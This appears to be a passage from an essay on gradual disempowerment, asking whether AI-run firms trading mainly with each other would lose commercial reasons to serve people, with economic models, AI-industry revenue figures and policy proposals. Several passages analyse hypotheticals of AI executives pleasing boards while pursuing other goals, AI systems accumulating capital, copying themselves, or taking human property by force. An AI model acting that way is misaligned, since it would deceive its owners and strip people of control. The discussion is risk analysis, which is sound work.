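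Critch answered that boards of directors would loosen their own control. In his scenario, each board tells its automated chief executive to consult it less often, because waiting for human approval slows the company and its rivals have stopped waiting. The AI may even warn the board that this will lead to decisions the board dislikes. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but none can risk doing so alone, and they fail to reach an agreement.

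Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy while no longer doing what the board really wants is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its owners do not share. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, pointed out that a few governments could force companies to stop. Governments have regulated industries and invaded countries over threats much smaller than human extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they too were about to die.

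These are good reasons to doubt that AI firms would wipe out their own shareholders if the AI did what it was told, but they are much less reassuring for everyone else. Purdue, for example, served its owners very well while people who took its drug became addicted and died.

Even shareholders have less protection than Christiano's question implies. Another commenter observed that a company can raise its share price by poisoning people who own its shares. A smoker whose pension fund owns Altria shares is in roughly this position, and may earn a few hundred dollars a year from the company while losing ten years of life to its cigarettes.

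### Who would lose power

Tom Davidson, another AI risk researcher, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people may stop earning wages, but he doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone with enough computers can make more copies. Governments could also tax what AI systems earn.

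On this view, a few people would gain enormous power while most people lost it. Davidson guesses that if AI systems did what people wanted, a few people would be about ten times as likely to end up with nearly all the power as everybody would be to lose it.

In his version, firms would still have human buyers, but only rich ones would matter to them. A yacht builder could do very well, while the customers of a company that sells cheap food might have no money. For someone who lives on wages, this might be hardly better than an economy with no human buyers at all.

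Replying to Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that owning something on paper may not give people control over it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how much it collects or who spends it. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on investments would rely on the state more than workers do. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power violently, citing the execution of Charles I. If people's ownership is secure, AI systems may have to take their property by force, which is a more familiar danger than gradual disempowerment.

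Davidson also saw no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI-run corporations, suggests a possible reason. The human owner of a successful corporation might pay the AI that runs it by letting the AI use some of the corporation's assets for the AI's own goals. If AI that received such pay worked better, owners who refused would fall behind.

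Ordinary people could keep some income if they owned shares in AI companies. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf said that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or Elon Musk's xAI. That is changing. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company needs to sell shares to the public. But people need savings to buy shares, and those who depend most on their wages usually have the least savings.

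Davidson's last objection is that the problem would emerge slowly, so people could respond as it developed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. The history of the four industries gives some support to the idea that people would respond. People did eventually push back against cigarettes, though it took decades. They would notice lost wages far sooner than smokers noticed lung cancer, so they might well act faster. But companies would have much more money to resist them, and people who had already lost their jobs would have less.

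### Trading with AI systems

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, questioned whether losing relative power would be bad. In a forum comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he compared people to the European aristocrats who lost influence during the Industrial Revolution. Many of them did not become poorer, because the economy grew, and most other people became better off. Similarly, people and AI systems with different goals could both gain from trade. He added that AI systems might themselves have interests that deserve respect.

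Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to offer if machines could do almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could trade land, businesses and investments, much as retired people live on their savings. Turner then objected that AI systems might manage their capital better than people manage theirs, and eventually own all capital.

A simple example shows how both of them could be right. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all wealth and AI systems with 1 per cent. If nobody spends anything, and people earn 5 per cent a year while AI systems earn 10 per cent, each side will own half after about 99 years. By then people will be about 125 times as rich as at the start, though they will have lost much of their relative power. They would be better off only if that wealth still bought what they needed. If AI systems had bid up the price of farmland to 500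 times its starting level, people could afford much less of it than before.

The gap in returns would disappear if people could have equally good AI systems invest for them, as Davidson expects. It would then matter a great deal whether those systems were loyal to their clients.

Barnett is right that trade usually benefits both sides, but only compared with not trading. Not trading is the disagreement point in Mohseni's terms, and it could leave people without land, savings or useful skills very badly off. Barnett also relies on laws to protect people from AI systems that are collectively far stronger than they are, which he compares to the way laws protect each of us from everybody else today. Turner doubted that chimpanzees could have drawn up laws to keep humans out of their forests. People have a better chance, because they already have laws and AI developers can train their systems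 to obey them, but relying on laws alone would be unwise.

### Who buys AI in 2026

AI companies already earn a great deal from other firms. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on AI in 2026, more than four times as much as in 2025. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits from optimism about this market. Even $177 billion is only about 0.6 per cent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, where households do most of the spending.

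OpenAI, which grew by selling ChatGPT to the public, has also shifted toward business customers. Its finance chief told investors in August that it now earned more from businesses than from consumers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (2026). Anthropic, which has focused on businesses for longer, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter.

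A few large buyers supply much of this money. Ramp, which issues company payment cards, tracked spending by more than 70,000 American firms. It found that 1 per cent of customers provided 80 per cent of what Anthropic and OpenAI earned from businesses, according to 许's article *AI交易裂缝扩大* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or roughly $1 billion. If either left, Anthropic would lose more than if a million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription.

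Some of the money AI firms earn also comes from customers funded by the same investors. In November 2025 the investment firm Coatue helped lead a $2.3 billion investment in Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Anysphere pays Anthropic to use Claude, and these payments help justify the value of Anthropic's shares. Three months later Coatue helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic. The chipmaker Nvidia invested in both companies.

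This looks a little like Alexander's steel and mining robots, but the investors expect to make a profit, not just keep money moving, and human programmers use Cursor to write software that other people want. If sales disappoint, investors can stop paying.

AI companies still seem to need their customers badly. The spending that Ramp tracks hardly grew in August and September 2026, and the average price customers paid for Anthropic's models fell by about half after mid-September, 许 reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Forlini calculates that its third-quarter revenue was about $16.9 billion, so the commitments equal nearly 12 years of revenue at that rate. A company that has promised to spend so much can't ignore its customers, though it may care more about what they pay than about what its products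 do to other people.

Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's main business plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI build better AI. If this works, Anthropic will need fewer people to develop its models, but it will still need customers.

AI agents that trade on behalf of firms also remain tied to people. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes hypothetical markets in which firms' agents negotiate directly with customers' agents, but says today's digital economy is built for humans to browse and compare. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a payment system that would remove some of the remaining ties by letting agents trade without people to open bank accounts, sign contracts or process payments. It argues that agents which depend on human intermediaries "remain tools rather than participants".

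### When a business is the customer

A firm can sell only to other firms and still depend on people. A steelmaker may never sell anything to a household, but it will lose business if people stop buying cars. OpenAI's advertising business is similar. Forlini reports that OpenAI had signed up 100,000 advertisers for ChatGPT by October 2026. They pay because people will see their advertisements, and they would leave if those people stopped using ChatGPT.

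People can sometimes restrain a company they never pay, through the firms that buy from it. Suppose a health insurer pays $1 million a year for an AI system that decides claims, and the system saves it $5 million by wrongly refusing some of them. If patients find out and enough of them leave to cost the insurer $6 million in profit, the insurer will want to fix the system or get rid of it, and the patients will have punished the AI company through the insurer.

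But if the departures cost only $2 million, the insurer still gains $2 million a year after paying for the system. Renewing the contract is profitable for the insurer, so the AI company has no commercial reason to make its product fairer.

Customers' influence can also fade along a chain of suppliers. Alexander suggests that if each of a hundred firms serves its customer slightly badly, the last may be doing something quite different from what anybody wanted. If each firm kept 99 per cent of what mattered to the buyer before it, only about 37 per cent would be left after a hundred steps. Few supply chains are that long, but a chain of AI agents hiring other agents could be.

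The people at the end of such a chain may be no better able to restrain a firm than Purdue's patients, who did not choose OxyContin or pay most of its price. Someone whose insurer, employer or landlord uses an AI system did not choose it either, and can often avoid it only by changing insurer, job or home.

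## What people would lose and keep if AI firms traded mainly with each other

Even an AI firm that sells directly to people may lose little income when they leave, if it earns most of its money from other firms.

### How much human revenue is enough

Let s be the share of a firm's revenue that comes from people, and b the fraction of that revenue the firm loses because it harmed them. Let g be the extra profit from the harm, as a fraction of the firm's profit. If profit is proportional to revenue, the departing customers cost the firm s × b of its profit. They restrain it if

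s × b > g

This condition is only a simple illustration and does not come from a published model. The table applies it to three firms that could each raise their profit 1 per cent by harming people.

| Revenue from people (s) | Share of it lost after the harm (b) | Profit lost (s × b) | Does the firm hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 14% | Yes |
| 3% | 20% | 0.6% | No |
| 70% | 1% | 0.7% | No |

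When b is 20 per cent, the firm holds back as long as people supply more than 5 per cent of its revenue. That share could fall from 70 to 6 per cent without changing what the firm does. People might therefore get very little warning before a further fall to 5 per cent removed the restraint completely.

The firm in the bottom row resembles the four industries, which depended on human users but lost few of them by harming them. The argument about AI concerns a fall in s, which removes little protection where b is already close to zero.

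The result also depends on the assumption about how fast profit falls when revenue falls. A payday loan shop that loses revenue still has to pay rent and wages, so an older shop's profit would fall about three times as fast as its revenue. If the same were true of the firm in the table that gets 3 per cent of its revenue from humans, losing a fifth of its human customers would cut its profit by about 1.9 per cent, which is enough to restrain it. AI companies that have promised to buy huge amounts of computing power may be in a similar position.

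### Less reason to addict people, and less reason to protect them

Some harms are profitable only if people are customers. Suppose a company could make its chatbot more addictive, so that people spent 10 per cent more on it and nobody left. If people supply 70 per cent of the company's revenue, its revenue rises by 7 per cent. If they supply 3 per cent, the rise is only 0.3 per cent, which may not cover the cost of redesigning the chatbot. A firm that hardly sells to people therefore has little reason to make its products addictive to them. It might still deceive people if their votes could stop it from doing something profitable.

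Other harms are profitable whoever the customers are. A factory that saves 1 per cent of its profit by dumping waste in a river saves just as much if all its customers are other factories, but it no longer risks losing 14 per cent of its profit when people find out. The people who drink from the river are now third parties rather than customers, and Armour and colleagues found no sign that British firms lost reputation by harming third parties.

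Firms could also outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, without breaking any law. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek treats both people and machines as entities that use up resources and supply work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the University of Virginia's business school, Darden. In Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he warns that superintelligent machines or enhanced humans could command so many resources that ordinary people fall below subsistence.

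Suppose a hectare of land would earn its owner $500 a year growing wheat or $5,000 a year covered in solar panels that power a data centre. Even if nobody involved wants people to go hungry, the owner will choose the panels unless people can pay far more for bread.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that in an astronomically rich economy, even a tiny share of income would make people wealthy. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) replies that a tiny share would buy very little if food stayed scarce and machines kept bidding up its price. Its example is biofuels, which played a part in recent famines. Bostrom is probably right about films, software and anything else that machines can make in unlimited amounts, but people would still need to buy food.

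### Whether all trade must end with a human buyer

Alexander recognised that it is hard to see how firms could trade only with each other, because somebody must eventually want what they make. Suppose a miller sells £40 of flour to a baker, who sells £100 of bread to households. Their sales total £140, but the price of the bread already includes the flour, so economists count only £100 as final demand. Final demand means purchases for consumption, investment, government use or export, not inputs that firms use up making other goods. The miller has no household customers, but would lose the whole £40 if households stopped buying bread. So a firm's s should arguably include money that reaches it from people through other firms.

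However, final demand also includes investment. If the baker spends £20 of profit on a new oven, the oven counts as final demand even though no household buys it. Bakers usually buy ovens to sell more bread later, but those sales can be a long way off. If owners always spend their profits on more machines, final demand can consist almost entirely of machines.

John von Neumann worked out how such an economy would grow in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). In his model, firms make goods from other goods, and owners reinvest all income beyond what workers need to live.

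Suppose one firm wears out 100 robots a year producing 110 truckloads of fuel, and another burns 100 truckloads of fuel producing 110 robots. If they trade their products, each can produce 10 per cent more the next year. After 50 years they produce about 117 times as much, though no person has consumed anything. Von Neumann proved that in such an economy the interest rate equals the growth rate, here 10 per cent, and that both depend only on the available technology.

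In theory, then, trade between firms does not have to end in human consumption. People eat in von Neumann's economy only because firms need workers, and he counts their food as an input to production, like fuel. If robots replaced the workers, food would no longer be an input, and the rest of the model would work as before. Korinek likewise showed that a "machine-only" economy is feasible in his framework.

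Von Neumann also assumed that firms could get unlimited labour and natural resources. A real loop of robots and fuel would run short of land, metal or energy. It would then either stop growing or take more of them from people.

### What the owners would have to be like

Full reinvestment requires owners who never want to spend their profits on themselves. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains that the economist Michio Morishima dropped this assumption in 1960 and let owners consume part of their profits. In the robot and fuel example, if owners consumed three tenths of their profits, the economy would grow by 7 per cent a year instead of 10, and some firms would have human customers again.

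Hardly anyone wants to keep accumulating robots without ever enjoying the proceeds, but a few such owners may be enough, because they would gradually come to own most of the capital. Suppose two people each own $100 million and earn 5 per cent a year. One spends 3 per cent of the fortune every year and the other spends nothing. After 100 years, the first has about $720 million and the second has about $13 billion, or 95 per cent of their combined wealth.

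Something like this already happens. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* summarises Thomas Piketty's finding that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly because they can hire better money managers. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns. But rich people die, and their heirs may spend extravagantly. An investment fund that never has to pay out, or an AI system that owns property, would be much more likely to keep reinvesting for centuries.

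AI systems might also come to favour machines over people through a kind of natural selection. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Systems that made more copies would become more common unless their owners stopped them.

Owners might instead neither spend their profits nor invest them. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Machines replace all the workers, who can then buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200 between them, so they leave machines idle.

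In a numerical version, workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners spend 20 per cent. When labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent, output falls by almost half. Imas doubts this will happen, because rich people keep finding new things to buy, they can invest what they don't spend, and governments would probably respond before the economy shrank.

Investment and spending by owners are good reasons to expect the economy to keep growing, but they don't give firms much reason to serve ordinary people. Owners' spending gives firms a reason to serve the rich, and investment can keep them busy serving other firms. People who live on wages therefore have little reason to be reassured by the objection that AI firms would have nobody to sell to.

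### Owning the machines

People who own firms can influence them without buying anything. Whether most people could do this depends on what they own. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy in which output, Y, depends on physical capital, K, and on thinking, which human work, H, or AI can supply:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

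Physical capital here includes computer chips and robots. Thinking and the machines that carry it out are each of little use without the other. Once AI can do all the essential thinking better than people, and firms can copy it cheaply, physical capital becomes the scarce input. Its share of income then approaches 100 per cent, while the shares going to human work and AI software approach zero.

*We Won't be Missed* also predicts that labour's share of income will approach zero if computers can do all valuable work. But it predicts that wages will settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, so people could keep earning money while becoming a negligible part of the economy.

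On this view, the capital that matters in the long run is data centres and robots, and most people own very little capital of any kind. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

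AI may concentrate ownership further. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) describe a café manager who knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Headquarters cannot easily obtain this knowledge, so it makes sense for the manager to own the café. If AI can learn the same things from sales records, headquarters can run every café itself, and the manager has less bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say early evidence mostly fits their prediction of larger firms and more concentrated industries, though they also describe conditions that would favour local control.

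Ownership depends on people's wealth and on a state that protects it, not on their work or shopping. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems own capital alongside people and respect their property. People's share of the economy still shrinks towards zero, because the AI part grows faster. If people and AI systems then compete for land, energy or minerals, the AI systems may stop respecting human property.

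### Courts and regulators

Courts can restrain a firm that sells nothing to people. If a firm has a chance p of having to pay a penalty equal to a fraction F of its profit, people restrain it when

s × b + p × F > g

The firm in the table that gets 3 per cent of its revenue from humans gains 1 per cent of its profit from the harm and loses 0.6 per cent when customers leave. A 10 per cent chance of a penalty worth 5 per cent of its profit would cost it another 0.5 per cent on average, just enough to restrain it. Even if it had no human customers, a 10 per cent chance of a penalty slightly above 10 per cent of its profit would be enough. In principle, fairly modest penalties could restrain firms in place of customers, provided that governments enforce them.

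In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores a worst case in which governments compete to develop AI and exempt the industry from rules on land, energy and data. In this scenario, more of the economy moves into the lightly regulated AI sector because costs are lower there. Ordinary laws remain in force but cover less and less of what firms do.

Firms may also threaten to leave. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), automated companies move away from a country that regulates them, or stop trading with it. Other countries offer them tax breaks, because such companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. This threat is more credible if the country's people buy little, since a firm that earned half its revenue there would hesitate to give that up.

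### Taxes and votes

Governments raise much of their money by taxing what people earn and spend, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy and employed. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, compares a state funded by AI companies to one funded by oil. It argues that such a state loses its incentive to look after its people, and that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

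This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for generous public services. But their citizens cannot vote their rulers out, which suggests that people can live comfortably in a state that doesn't need their taxes and still have little say in how it is run. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive if they are in place before the money arrives.

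Carvalho expects governments to lose income tax revenue just as unemployed workers need more help. Governments would then have to ask AI companies for the money, which would give the companies influence over how it is spent. The companies could also avoid some taxes by keeping their patents in a tax haven and charging their subsidiaries elsewhere to use them. Governments could probably tax data centres more reliably, because they are harder to move than patents.

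People who lost their jobs could still have some leverage through voting, which depends less directly on their economic importance. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a billionaire's. *How to Count AIs* argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if AI systems run corporations.

But Carvalho points out that elites have had practical reasons to share power. They needed people to work and fight, and industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent revolutions. If machines could work and fight instead, elites would have less reason to pay for public schools or accept losing an election.

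In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people lose control of elections more directly, because robots become legal persons and outnumber them as both voters and consumers. People could avoid this simply by not giving robots the vote, so it is much less worrying than a government that ignores the votes people cast.

### Land and electricity

AI firms need land for data centres and factories, and electricity to run them. People can refuse to supply either, even if they buy nothing from the firms. A town that leases land to a data centre for $1 million a year can threaten to end the lease if the company pollutes the town's water. If the town sells the land for $20 million, it loses that threat, although it may still be able to refuse planning permission or a connection to the grid.

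This leverage depends more on people's control of scarce resources than on their spending. Carvalho notes that minerals may be one of the few things that give poorer countries any bargaining power over AI companies. But AI companies are already buying their own supplies, and he mentions Amazon's $650 million purchase of a nuclear-powered data centre in Pennsylvania. Firms that own their land and power stations need less from their neighbours, and the neighbours' property rights have value only if a court will enforce them.

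### Paying people a share of the income

Some proposals would give people another source of income after their wages fall. A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of capital or of the income from it. Growiec and colleagues prefer policies that distribute income from capital, whether through shares or a basic income funded by capital taxes.

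A tax on AI use would eventually raise little, because AI software would earn only a small share of income. Suppose an economy's total income is $100 billion, of which physical capital earns $95 billion, AI software $3 billion and human workers $2 billion. A 20 per cent tax on AI software would raise $0.6 billion, while the same tax on capital would raise $19 billion. In the short run, however, AI software may earn a large share of income, and taxing it could reduce inequality more than taxing capital.

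If people received that $19 billion and spent it along with their wages, they would account for about a fifth of the economy's spending. A firm with an average share of that spending would have an s of about 20 per cent. If a fifth of those customers would leave after being harmed, the firm would risk 4 per cent of its profit. Basic capital could therefore preserve some restraint as well as feeding people. But it would not raise b, the share of customers who would leave after being harmed. Smokers with a basic income, for example, would still be addicted to cigarettes.

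Basic capital has an advantage over a basic income because it grows automatically with the economy. Governments would have to keep raising a basic income, and capital owners would lobby them not to. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again, with payday borrowers among the first to sell. Both policies would work better if countries cooperated, since owners can move capital abroad.

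Imas also supports giving people a stake in capital through a public fund like Alaska's, which he thinks would discourage investment less than a tax on AI companies would. Such a fund could start small while most people still have wages, which makes it more practical than redistributing capital after they have lost them.

### Keeping people in work

Other proposals try to slow the loss of wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that a voluntary agreement between firms cannot solve the problem, since each firm would gain by breaking it. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) gives more reason for hope, because in its model a firm's best choice can depend on what other firms do.

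Suppose a human team costs a firm $100,000 a year however many orders it handles, while AI costs $10 per order. If other firms keep their staff, those workers have money to spend, and the firm gets 12,000 orders. The team is then cheaper than AI, which would cost $120,000. If other firms replace their staff, orders fall to 8,000 and AI is cheaper, at $80,000. Either outcome can last, so firms might keep human teams if they expected others to do the same. *The Reverse Big Push* proposes payments between firms to steer them towards a better outcome without using public money.

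This works only while human teams are nearly as cheap as AI. If AI cost $1 per order, it would be cheaper than a human team at any plausible number of orders, and each firm would automate regardless of what the others did. The proposal could delay automation, but probably not for long if AI keeps getting cheaper.

### Protecting the industries that serve people

Critch (2024), in *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*, proposes protecting what he calls the human economy, whose industries have a commercial reason to keep people alive. He wants these industries to gain enough from AI over the next few years to keep up with the machine economy and lobby for people's interests. He calls this "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", by analogy with industries that gain control of their regulators. He has started a health care company, and a fund he works with gives grants to businesses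 that serve people.

The plan makes political sense. A hospital company would lose all its patients if people died out, so it has good reason to oppose anyone who threatens the water supply. Small industries can also be politically powerful. Farming makes up only about 1 per cent of the American economy, yet farmers have won large subsidies for decades.

But a health care company can still harm its patients, as Purdue did. Customers' spending alone will not select the helpful businesses Critch wants, so his plan still needs regulators and courts.

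A more serious objection is that people would have no way to enforce the arrangement if they had already lost their economic, political and military power. Critch accepts this and says people must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. He thinks patients have some power now because they are health care's final customers. But that power comes from their money or from someone who pays on their behalf, so it would shrink with their incomes unless they had another source.

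Health care companies would also need land, energy and computing power, and firms in the machine economy could outbid them. A country might prevent this by reserving farmland, water and some of its electricity for human use. Such a law would be much easier to pass while farmers, hospitals and voters still have more power than firms in the machine economy.
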